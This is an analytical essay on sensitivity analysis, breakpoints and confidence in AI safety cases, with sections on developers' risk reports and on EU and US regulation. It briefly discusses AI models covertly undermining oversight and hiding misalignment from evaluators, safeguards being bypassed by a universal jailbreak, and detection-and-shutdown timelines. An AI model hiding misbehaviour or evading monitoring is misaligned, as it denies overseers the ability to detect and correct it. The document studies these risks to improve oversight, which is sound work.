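The researchers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue that when a calculation gives a very small probability of disaster, the chance that the calculation is flawed can matter more than its result. The overall probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

A calculation supplies only the first term on the right, P(disaster | sound). Suppose a developer calculates a yearly risk of 1 in 100 million, against a limit of 1 in 10 million. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the calculation is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of 1 in a million, which is ten times the limit. The total risk would stay within the limit only if the chance of a serious flaw were below about 1 in 11,000. Few people could claim that for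 a calculation built on expert judgment, and the apparent misprint in the formula of Clymer and colleagues shows that errors reach published work.

A calculated risk of one in a hundred million can be too high by at most that amount, but it can be too low by far more. This answers the objection that a flaw might just as well have made the risk look too high. A better objection is that nobody can measure the chance of disaster given an unknown flaw, so the developer replaces one doubtful number with another. The argument therefore shows only that very small figures deserve little trust, and does not provide a corrected figure. It matters much less for a calculated risk of 10%, to which a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw could add at most 0.1 percentage points.

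A second calculation by a different method helps. If each calculation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. That chance is higher if both calculations depend on the same experts or data.

### When one input is enough

One-way analysis has some advantages over global methods. A reviewer can repeat it with a calculator, and it needs no probability distributions, unlike Sobol indices and delta. It also gives a breakpoint in ordinary units, such as days of delay, that people can compare with evidence, whereas a Sobol index of 0.7 does not show how far the input can change before the margin is gone.

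These advantages are decisive when one input dominates whatever values the others take within their ranges. Analysts can check for this with a screening method such as the statistician Max Morris's method of elementary effects. They choose a random starting point, change each input in turn by a set step, and record how much the result changes, then repeat this from other starting points. An input is influential if its average effect, ignoring sign, is large. If its effect varies a lot between starting points, the input interacts with others or acts nonlinearly. With ten inputs and ten starting points, the method takes 110 runs, because each starting point needs one run plus one per input.

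The invented misuse example has only three inputs, so an analyst can check every combination of the ends of their ranges.

| Change | Smallest effect on expected harm | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, from 17 to 23 | 1.6 units | 19.8 units |
| Chance of success, from 0.3% to 3% | 41.3 units | 68.3 units |
| Damage, from 90 to 110 | 1.0 units | 13.8 units |

The smallest effect of the chance of success is twice the largest effect of any other input. If every value in each range is equally likely, the chance of success has a first-order Sobol index of 94%, so it also ranks first under the global method.

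The breakpoint for the chance of success depends on the other two inputs. It is 1.25% with both at their best estimates, but 0.99% with both at the unfavorable ends of their ranges. Reporting both figures takes one more line of arithmetic and shows a reviewer how much protection the one-way result loses when the other inputs are wrong too.

Screening also finds inputs that hardly matter. *The future of sensitivity analysis* lists this among the uses of the method, because analysts can then hold those inputs constant or remove them from later work. They should do so only if the screening covered wide enough ranges, since an input varied by only 5% may look harmless when its assumed value is wrong by a factor of five. Screening can also miss an abrupt change in the safety margin between two test points.

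## How should the result be reported in a safety case?

Decision-makers can use a breakpoint only if they can see the number and judge it. A safety case consists of an argument built from claims and evidence, so the analyst has to state the breakpoint as a claim that evidence can support or refute. Decision-makers also need to know how much confidence the whole argument deserves, which can be far less than the confidence in any one part.

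### Turning a breakpoint into a claim

Lee and colleagues define a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, and evidence as material that establishes facts, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the two. In their example of a system for process analysis, the organisation claims that the risk is acceptable because the risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25.

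Suppose, for illustration, that the organisation calculates the score as

score = 0.02 + 8 × f × m

where f is the share of outputs that contain a serious error, m is the share of those errors that staff miss, and 8 is a weight for the damage an error does. With best estimates of 10% for f and 20% for m, the score is 0.18. If f stays at 10%, the score reaches 0.25 when m is 28.75%, or about 29%.

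The organisation can now replace the claim "the score is below 0.25" with three smaller ones: the formula is right, f is no higher than 10%, and staff miss less than 29% of serious errors. The organisation can easily test the last claim by planting known errors and counting how many of them staff miss. A critic can also challenge that claim directly, for instance by pointing out that planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater.

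Without the formula, a count of missed errors would have no connection to the threshold. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare AI safety cases with those in older industries and find a similar gap in a published template for cyber risk. The template places evidence under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument in between. They also find that the vast majority of analyses in this literature are qualitative. Qualitative reasoning can be sound, and they accept it as a method, but it doesn't produce a breakpoint.

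Some safety engineers distrust numbers in safety arguments. Goal Structuring Notation, a common way of drawing a safety case as a tree, has none by design. A white paper from the operating system maker BlackBerry QNX suggests that the notation's designers thought quantification was always partly a fiction. A breakpoint still fits into such a tree, because "staff miss less than 29% of serious errors" is an ordinary claim that can be included without calculating a probability for the whole tree.

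### Confidence in the whole argument

Some analysts do want that probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, try to calculate it for a small part of a cyber safety case, using a method that Bloomfield and Rushby developed. The claim is that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline. It depends on three sub-claims:

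- monitoring detects every new attack within one day
- staff update the safety case within five days of detection
- the developer takes the model offline within one day of the update showing that the system is no longer safe.

Each sub-claim needs evidence and a supporting claim that the evidence is relevant and trustworthy. A seventh component is the claim that the three sub-claims together are enough. If all seven have to hold and they are independent, the confidence in the main claim is the product of the seven probabilities. When the probabilities are equal, 95% confidence in the main claim requires

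p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.993

Each component therefore needs 99.3% confidence. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach this for claims about future attacks. The requirement becomes stricter with more components, and with 50, each would need 99.9%.

They also try adding up the doubts. If each of the seven components has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the doubts total 4.9%, which leaves 95.1% confidence. The two methods agree closely here but not when confidence is low. With illustrative probabilities between 60% and 90%, multiplying them gives 17%, but the doubts total 150%, so the second method gives a confidence of zero.

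Adding up the doubts does not require independence, although Barrett and colleagues list it as an assumption of both methods. The chance that at least one component is wrong cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances, however the doubts are related. Seven components, each with 99.3% confidence, therefore give an overall confidence of at least 95.1%. If a common cause made the components either all right or all wrong, overall confidence would be 99.3%.

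Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer could raise confidence in a claim by offering different lines of argument for it. As with two calculations of the same risk, this works only if the arguments do not share a weakness.

The calculation also treats each sub-claim as either true or false. A detection that takes two days makes the first sub-claim false, but the developer would still meet the seven-day limit if staff updated the safety case in three days instead of five. A time margin, calculated as seven days minus the total time taken, accounts for this. Because the three time limits add up to exactly seven days, the margin is zero if the developer uses all the time they allow.

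Another problem, which Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, is that a more thorough safety case tends to score lower, because each extra claim adds some doubt. A developer that reports only the final percentage can improve it by leaving claims out. Bloomfield and Rushby's method lets analysts adjust the figure by hand to compensate, but this makes the result more subjective.

The calculation is more useful for deciding which doubt to investigate first. In the illustrative version, one defeater is that new attacks have sometimes gone undetected for weeks. Refuting it raises confidence in the main claim from 17% to 25%. Another defeater is that managers under pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. Refuting that one raises confidence only to 20%. These comparisons also depend on invented probabilities, but the ranking may still be correct even when errors in those probabilities make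 the overall confidence figure meaningless.

### One doubt in several branches

A tree diagram doesn't show when two branches depend on the same person, test or piece of equipment. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) describes a safety case that had already been issued when someone discovered that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment, wherever those tests appeared in the argument.

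An ordinary sensitivity analysis varies the confidence in one item of evidence at a time. In one of their examples, two items support the claim that an algorithm is correct. The engineers are 90% confident in some test results, but the tests could never cover every case, so they give only 17% support to the claim. A formal proof would settle the matter, but the engineers are only 50% sure that it contains no mistake. If nothing else supports the claim, the combined confidence is

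1 − (1 − 0.90 × 0.17) × (1 − 0.50 × 1) = 58%

Being certain of the test results would raise this figure by less than one percentage point. Raising confidence in the proof to 90% would bring the figure to 92%, so the engineers should have an expert check the proof.

To find shared weaknesses, Hobbs and colleagues annotate each item of evidence with who produced and approved it, what equipment they used, when they submitted and approved it, and how many pages it has. They also record whether the approver checked the content or only confirmed that colleagues had followed the right process. A program then looks for suspicious patterns, lowers the confidence in everything that shares the suspect factor, and recalculates the confidence in the main claim.

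They tested the program on an artificial safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims, 5 strategies and 42 items of evidence. It flagged a 29-page report that a fictional engineer, Jane Green, had approved less than three hours after its submission. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports. Doubting all her approvals reduced confidence in the main claim by 67.68%. An analyst who doubted one report at a time could easily have missed this.

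The example shows that the method can find a shared weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are or how much they usually matter. Hobbs and colleagues have not yet applied it to a real safety case. They found it tedious to enter the annotations by hand, although a company could extract most of them from its records. They also admit that people can evade the checks, for example by leaving a report unread for two days before approving it.

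In an AI safety case, many test results may depend on the same harness, grading rule or red team. The whole argument can also depend on one assumption. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight intentionally. Several later claims rely on the lack of observed misalignment (harmful behaviour that the developer did not intend) as evidence that misalignment is rare. This reasoning fails if models can hide such behaviour.

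As an invented example, suppose severe hidden misalignment has a probability of 0.1%, and Anthropic would fail to stop the resulting harm 20% of the time. The chance of harm is then 0.02%. If the first claim is false, the two figures might be 2% and 80%, which would make the chance of harm 1.6%, or 80 times as high. Changing only the first figure would raise it to 0.4%, and changing only the second would raise it to 0.08%. Even a 10% chance that the first claim is false would raise the overall chance of harm to about 0.18%, nine times the original estimate.

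Anthropic at least states this assumption openly and puts it first, so critics can easily find it. Annotating every later claim that relies on it would also let readers see how much of the argument fails if the assumption is wrong.

### What to report

A reviewer needs eight pieces of information to judge a margin that depends on one parameter. The table gives them for the 0.18 example, using the formula above and some additional invented numbers.

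| Item | Example entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Definition and best estimate | m, the share of serious errors that staff miss: 20% | People who define a "serious error" differently will measure different margins |
| Range and who set it | 10% to 35%, set by three outside specialists before anyone calculated the breakpoint | A developer can make a margin look secure by choosing a narrow range |
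| Margin at different values | 0.15 at 10%, 0.07 at 20%, 0.03 at 25%, −0.01 at 30%, −0.05 at 35% | A curve shows whether the margin shrinks steadily or suddenly |
| Breakpoint | 29% | Reviewers can compare it with evidence without trusting the range |
| Chance of being beyond it | 10% if values near 20% are the most likely; 25% if all values in the range are equally likely | A breakpoint inside the range may be likely or remote |
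| Interacting inputs | If f is 12% instead of 10%, the breakpoint falls to 24% | The breakpoint is only as reliable as the other estimates |
| Indicator to monitor | The share of 400 planted errors that staff miss each month | The parameter can change after release |
| Early action | At 24%, add a second reviewer for every output | The organisation needs time to act while it still has a margin |

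The full table shows a chance of between 1 in 10 and 1 in 4 that staff miss too many errors for the system to be acceptable. A score of 0.18 looks comfortable when compared only with its threshold.

The organisation has to allow for measurement error when it chooses the trigger for early action. If m rose to the breakpoint, the monthly test with 400 planted errors would give a result below the 24% trigger in fewer than one month in 50. With only 100 planted errors, this would happen in about one month in eight. Even with the larger test, if m stayed at 20%, the organisation would have a little over a one-in-four chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It also has to monitor f, because if f rose to 12%, the margin would already be gone when m reached the trigger.

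Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for focusing too much on the moment of release and too little on the rest of a system's life. In aviation, by comparison, engineers argue that an engine is safe by citing both its test results and the design decisions that made failure less likely. The last two items in the table partly answer this criticism by requiring the developer to keep measuring after release and to decide in advance what it will do. They don't cover decisions during development, such as what data to train a model on. Feakins and colleagues also expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for AI, so their criticism supports the monitoring more than the calculation.

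The executives who approve a release may have little technical training, so Barrett and colleagues recommend giving them diagrams with a short explanation and showing the whole probability distribution instead of a single percentage. They also recommend stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety, because patients are more willing to accept a drug when told that 90% of people have no side effects than when told that 10% do. In the example, the organisation should therefore report a 10% to 25% chance of missing too many errors, not a 75% to 90% chance of success.

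Staff can also fill in a table like this without thinking. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* that safety cases can turn into paperwork that does little for safety. A review highlighted this danger after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. They support safety cases but acknowledge critics' point that there is little robust evidence of how well such cases work as a form of regulation. A reviewer can guard against empty paperwork by asking for the records behind the entries, such as the monthly results and the date the specialists set the range.

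### Reporting only a pessimistic bound

A developer could avoid most of this work by setting every uncertain input to the bad end of its range and reporting only the result. This method needs no probabilities. If the result is still under the threshold, the developer has a strong case, provided the ranges and the formula are right.

In the example, with m at 35% and f at 12%, the score is 0.36, so the system fails. But this figure doesn't show whether both inputs are likely to be that bad at once, or what would reduce the score. An organisation that looked only at the bound might abandon a useful system.

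The full report shows that missed errors are the problem. If a second reviewer catches half of the errors that the first one misses, the best estimate of the score falls from 0.18 to 0.10 and the pessimistic bound from 0.36 to 0.19, which is below the threshold. The organisation could then release the system based on the bound, but it needed the sensitivity analysis to find this improvement.

A pessimistic bound can also hide progress. When Barrett and colleagues add up the doubts in their illustrative case, refuting the defeater about undetected attacks reduces the total from 150% to 125%. Both totals exceed 100%, so confidence stays at zero, whereas under the product method it rises from 17% to 25%.

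It makes sense to calculate the bound first and do the longer analysis only if the bound exceeds the threshold. For very severe harms, a developer may still want to base its decision on the bound, as OpenAI did when it took precautions because it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. Also publishing the best estimate would not weaken such a decision and would let outsiders see how cautious the developer had been.

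### What developers publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish test results and publicly describe their safeguards, but they often state their conclusions in words or as above or below a threshold.

Anthropic began publishing Risk Reports in 2026 to assess the catastrophic risks its systems pose, given their capabilities and the company's safeguards. According to the LessWrong post, the August edition's model of misalignment divides the expected harm into parts and writes each part as a product of several terms. Of the eight terms the post lists, Anthropic rates four as low, one as very low, one as somewhat low and one as high. The post gives no rating for the remaining term.

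Readers can't multiply ratings given in words. If "low" could mean anything from 1% to 10%, the product of two low probabilities could be anything from 0.01% to 1%, a hundredfold range. Changes in a rating are hard to interpret for the same reason. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating shows that the assessed risk rose, but not how much of the safety margin the increase used up.

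Some risks have no threshold from which to measure a margin. The rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that offensive cyber capability accounts for more of the changes in Anthropic's report than anything else, yet it has no chapter or formal rating there and no threshold in Anthropic's policy. The post also notes that Anthropic still rates the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because its models now score too high on its best task-based tests for the results to be informative.

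The reports are still valuable to outsiders. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of them at first but now credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming information. Anthropic also gives a coverage date of 15 July for the August edition, so readers can tell it does not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out later that month.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes the models' test results and safeguards, Anthropic concludes that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That difficulty could be a key parameter, but to use it in the misuse model of Clymer and colleagues, Anthropic would have to express it as a length of time, which a reviewer could compare with a breakpoint.

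OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra "meets our Critical threshold" for cybersecurity. The relevant margin is therefore now the risk margin, which a capability threshold does not quantify.

OpenAI keeps a dated record of changes to Astra's system card. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. Any developer that reports a margin should keep a similar record, because changing the test can change the margin even if the model stays the same.

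Google DeepMind bases its framework on Critical Capability Levels. Its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* defines each one as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to cause severe harm by a foreseeable route. According to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*, the company's safety reports contain full test results and mitigation plans, and its model cards contain summaries.

Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to trigger early action. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that one model crossed the alert threshold for helping cyberattackers without reaching the critical level. The tests included hacking challenges at three levels of difficulty and eight challenges covering skills such as reconnaissance and tool development. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary, reports that Gemini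 3.1 Pro also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level.

The warning time an alert gives depends on the gap between the alert level and the critical level, the speed of progress and the time between tests. Suppose the alert is set at half the critical level and capability doubles every four months. A developer that tests every month would have at least three months to respond after detecting that a model had passed the alert level. A developer that tests every six months could find a model just below the alert level in one test and well over the critical level in the next.

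## Should frontier AI developers be required to run these analyses?

Frontier AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to calculate a breakpoint and whether to disclose it. Laws in the EU and three American states require the largest developers to assess severe risks and disclose some of the results. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a breakpoint, although its safety chapter does not use the term "sensitivity analysis".

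### The EU Code of Practice

The Code is a way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the safety rules for the most advanced models. Under Measure 4.1, a developer normally defines measurable tiers of risk, based mainly on capability, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It must apply a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the margin has to allow for three sources of uncertainty:

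- changes in the risk itself, such as gains in capability after the assessment
- errors in the assessment, such as under-elicitation, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been
- failures of the safeguards, for instance because someone gets around them.

The Code requires an "appropriate" margin without specifying its size. But under Measure 7.2, the developer must send the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, a report detailing the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification "would no longer hold".

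For the invented safeguard in the earlier example, the developer could write that the justification fails if the safeguard adds less than 45 days of delay, which is a breakpoint. It could instead write that the justification fails if the safeguard becomes much less effective. Both answers seem to satisfy the wording, but only the first is easy to check, because a red team can show that the delay has fallen below 45 days. Measure 7.6 obliges the developer to update its report when one of the conditions occurs, and under the second answer it can always argue that its safeguard is not yet "much less effective".

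Under Measure 3.4, developers must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they may do so in words such as "moderate" or "critical", which makes vaguer answers easier to defend.

Other parts of the Code require some of the work behind a sensitivity analysis. Developers have to compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. For the hypothetical safeguard, this comparison would show that the margin depends on the safeguard, but not that it disappears at 45 days.

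An appendix ties the depth of safeguard testing to how much the decision depends on each safeguard. To follow that rule, a developer must first work out what happens to the margin when a safeguard fails. The glossary also gives varying "individual parts of model evaluations", such as the strength of prompts, as one example of how to show that a test is sound, so a developer can use other methods.

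The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta had not signed by the end of July 2026, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, but have to demonstrate compliance another way.

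### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now request technical documents, evaluate models itself, demand corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set of requests covered the safety and security of models, outside evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced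 models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These inquiries show that the AI Office is willing to use its powers on leading developers, but the public descriptions do not indicate whether it has asked anyone to justify the size of a safety margin.

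### State laws in America

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for large frontier developers. The first, California's SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| Law | Risk assessment and disclosure | Outside assessment | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | Developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators | 1 January 2026 |
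| New York RAISE Act | Broadly the same pattern | No annual audit | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Broadly the same pattern | Annual independent audit | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Not its main subject | Sets up a process for approving independent assessors | Enacted 9 September 2026 |

(The New York date comes from Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, published in April 2026.)

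SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a developer to describe how it sets and assesses capability thresholds. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It must also send summaries of the risks from its internal use of models to the state, normally every three months. None of these provisions requires the developer to state how far a result is from a threshold or what would close that gap.

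SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption would probably cover a developer that picks the most favourable of several defensible parameter values.

However, the law requires a large developer to follow its own published framework, so a promise in that framework to report a breakpoint for every model would be legally binding. This also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the framework's promises few and vague.

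Illinois went further than the other two states. Developers there must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). The state's House passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), which suggests that audits are not very divisive, at least in Illinois.

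An audit of compliance does not have to test a safety margin, though. If a developer's framework doesn't mention sensitivity, an auditor could confirm that the developer followed every step even though the margin depends on one person's guess.

California's SB 813 could provide independent reviewers to look more closely. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes a state system of independent organisations that assess the risks and safeguards of AI models. The bill became law on 9 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

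That same day, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in the United States. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who heads OpenAI's global policy work, wants Congress to require common tests and independent assessments for the handful of companies with the most capable models. Lehane also proposes requiring developers to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour and show that their safeguards work, which is close to requiring a safety case. OpenAI endorsed SB 813 and three other California bills, some of which it had declined to support before.

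A developer's support for regulation is useful evidence that it considers the rules workable, but not that they are strict enough, since a company has an interest in supporting rules it can easily meet. Lehane's proposals also include no limit on how close a model may be to a threshold, and no method for developers to show that the remaining gap is real.

### Why require it?

Supporters of stronger regulation usually ask for audits, tests and disclosure rather than sensitivity analysis by name, but several of their arguments apply to it.

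Developers have a commercial reason to choose favourable values. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), a proposal to adapt bank regulation to AI, points out that banks have made their assets look less risky by choosing helpful assumptions for their own models. This can be done without lying. Suppose a developer's central estimate of yearly harm is 40 units, against a limit of 25. If the analysis involves four debatable choices, and taking the favourable option each time lowers the estimate by 15%, the estimate falls to about 21 units. A reviewer might accept each choice separately, and the developer would then report a margin of about 4 units even though its central estimate is 15 units over the limit.

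A duty to report breakpoints would make this harder, because the developer would also have to disclose that the margin disappears if it reverses two of its four favourable choices, which brings the estimate to 29 units.

Outsiders also can't recompute a margin from what developers publish. Anthropic's risk ratings, for example, are mostly words, which can't be used in a calculation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) complains that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether developers comply. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) also questions whether disclosure-based regulation is adequate for catastrophic risks. These doubts are justified for safety margins, because a developer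 can publish everything SB 53 requires without giving the formula or the inputs.

If reporting is voluntary, developers are also likely to publish mainly the analyses that make them look good. VanderWeele and Mathur suspected that epidemiologists report E-values mainly when they are large, and developers have more money at stake than epidemiologists. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it found that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them gave the public consistent and sufficient information.

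Supporters can also point out that nuclear operators and banks have to test their margins under severe conditions, and that British officials have to calculate switching values before they recommend a spending proposal. Mehta lists several ways AI differs from banking, including that it has no balance sheet to audit, has no market prices that reveal a company's risk, and changes much faster. Another difference is that a central bank can lend money to limit the damage when a bank fails, but no institution can do anything equivalent after a misaligned AI system has spread. Checking a margin beforehand is therefore more important for AI, though it is also harder because good measurements are lacking.

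### Objections and replies

A requirement to report numbers could make weak estimates look scientific. Mehta concedes that a system of ratios and buffers might bring "the appearance of rigour" without the conditions that make such tools work in banking, but replies that regulators should treat the numbers as early measurements to test and correct in pilot exercises.

This is a good plan for a pilot but a weak defence of a binding limit, because a company could lose a product over a number that later proves wrong. A duty to report breakpoints is easier to defend than a duty to stay below a calculated risk, because the developer only has to claim that its argument fails below 45 days, not that 45 days is the true delay. The breakpoint still depends on the formula, and it fell from 45 days to 21 in the example with a heavier tail. A sensible rule would therefore require developers to report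 the breakpoint under at least two plausible formulas, with no more digits than the inputs justify.

Companies might also focus on the reported number and neglect the risk it is meant to measure. If a regulator named the token budget as the parameter to report, a developer could raise the budget while testing with a poor harness. Mehta calls metric gaming the most structurally important way the proposed system could fail, and suggests copying a defence from bank regulation called an output floor.

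Under this rule, a bank may use its own model, but the risk-weighted assets it reports can't be less than 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. Suppose a bank has €8 billion of capital, and its risk-weighted assets are €100 billion by the standard method but €50 billion by its own model. Using its own figure, its capital ratio would be 16%. The rule raises the reported assets to €72.5 billion, which lowers the ratio to about 11%.

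In the invented misuse calculation, the developer's 0.9% chance of success gives 18 units of harm, against a limit of 25. A regulator could apply a floor to that result. If the regulator's standard value for the chance of success were 2%, the standard result would be 40 units and the floor 29, so the developer would fail. At 1.7%, the floor would be just under 25 and the developer would pass. An output floor limits the developer's freedom to choose a favourable value, but it can make the regulator's choice the key parameter, so the regulator should have to publish a breakpoint for it too.

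Compliance costs could fall hardest on small companies. Mehta warns that only large developers may be able to afford heavy requirements, which would protect them from competition. Lehane argues that national rules should not cover startups or researchers who are far from the frontier. SB 53's computing and revenue thresholds already address much of this problem.

Once a large developer has a risk model, the calculation is cheap. Further testing costs more, but some of the most informative tests are affordable. The two ARC Prize runs that gave such different results for Astra cost about $45,000 together, which is less than 0.01% of the revenue at which SB 53's main duties begin. Building a risk model from nothing, or measuring how much an AI model helps real novices, would be far more expensive. A regulator should therefore demand more evidence only about the inputs that could remove the margin,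 rather than a precise estimate of every input.

Disclosure could help attackers, so both Samwald and colleagues and the California legislature allow developers to withhold sensitive details from published documents. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing that a safeguard must delay novices by at least 45 days, but a list of the steps at which novices fail, or of the prompts that defeat the safeguard fastest, could be dangerous. Developers can publish the required delay and send such lists to a regulator.

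Secrecy has its own risks, because the regulator could misuse what it receives. Mehta describes how a government could use safety reports to monitor companies' capabilities or punish those that fall out of favour. The suggested protections include legal limits on how officials use the data, court review of major decisions, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Collecting only the formula, the inputs and the test results, but not the model itself, would also reduce the damage from a leak.

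The most serious objection is that the risk models are too immature. Murray and colleagues advised against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their models of cyberattacks, and Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for AI. If a law required developers to report a breakpoint now, some would have to invent a formula to produce one.

An immature model can still show that a margin is unsupported. In the ransomware study, human experts sometimes estimated an increase in risk more than ten times as large as simulated experts did. If a developer's margin is only threefold and rests on estimates like these, choosing different experts could eliminate it, which a regulator would want to know. A developer that cannot build a credible formula could explain why and describe the evidence that would change its conclusion.

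This reply works only if few developers are in that position. If every developer reported that its margin was unsupported, regulators would have to stop every release or start ignoring the reports. For risks that nobody can model yet, it would make more sense to require tests of the individual inputs, such as elicitation and response time, and add the full calculation later.

### Designs for a duty

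Lawmakers could write a duty in several ways, and they could combine them.

| Design | What it would reveal | Main weakness | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | A breakpoint that anyone can compare with evidence | Developers leave out sensitive details | Published summaries under SB 53 |
| Confidential filing | The formula and inputs, to a regulator | The public has to trust the regulator | Reports to the AI Office under the EU Code |
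| Stresses set by a regulator | How each developer's margin holds up under the same conditions | It can miss one developer's particular weakness | Stress tests for banks and nuclear plants |
| Independent recomputation | Whether the margin survives different inputs | It needs skilled people with access to secrets | Illinois's audits, which check compliance |
| A duty only near the threshold | A detailed analysis of the riskiest models | A favourable estimate could avoid the duty | Lighter rules in the EU Code for models no riskier than earlier ones |

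Publication and confidential filing work well together. The EU Code already has developers give the AI Office their full reports, normally by the time a model goes on the market, and publish a shorter version where necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The shorter version needs only a high-level description of the results, so the public may never see a breakpoint even if the AI Office does.

If a regulator sets the stresses, the developer can't choose a mild scenario. A regulator could specify, for example, that someone publishes a universal jailbreak on the day of release. The developer would then report how long it would have before the risk crossed its threshold, and how quickly it could respond. The result would be a time margin, as in the European nuclear tests. A second stress could fix a large token budget and test several harnesses, and a third could use the fastest growth rate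 that the evidence supports.

Developers are easier to compare when they all run the same set of stresses, but even a severe test can miss the input that matters, as in the example of the invented bank with long-term bonds. The regulator could also require each developer to run a reverse stress test, which starts from a breach of the developer's own threshold and works backward to what could cause it.

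The best protection against a developer choosing favourable inputs is to have an independent reviewer redo the calculation, if the reviewer can change those inputs. A reviewer who only repeats the developer's calculation will catch arithmetic errors, such as the apparent misprint in Clymer and colleagues' formula, but will reproduce every optimistic assumption.

Reviewers may be hard to find. The EU Code requires outside evaluation of many models, but exempts developers that search properly, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody qualified. Reviewers paid by the developer may also hesitate to give bad news. California's AB 1405, which OpenAI endorsed, would set independence and accountability standards for AI auditors.

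Requiring the analyses only for models near a threshold would save effort, but the developer's own estimate determines whether its model is near. Suppose a law applies only when expected harm is over 12.5 units, half the limit of 25. If the hypothetical developer estimates a 0.9% chance of success, it expects 18 units of harm and has to do the analysis. If it estimates 0.6%, which is well within the plausible range of 0.3% to 3%, it expects 12 units and is exempt.

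The trigger should therefore be either something the developer can't easily adjust, such as training compute or revenue, or the result with every input at the bad end of its range. The second option would exempt only developers whose models stay under the limit in the worst case. The EU Code takes a similar approach to "similarly safe or safer" models, which must score no higher than an earlier, safe model on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer must also include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information.

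### Mehta's bank-style buffers

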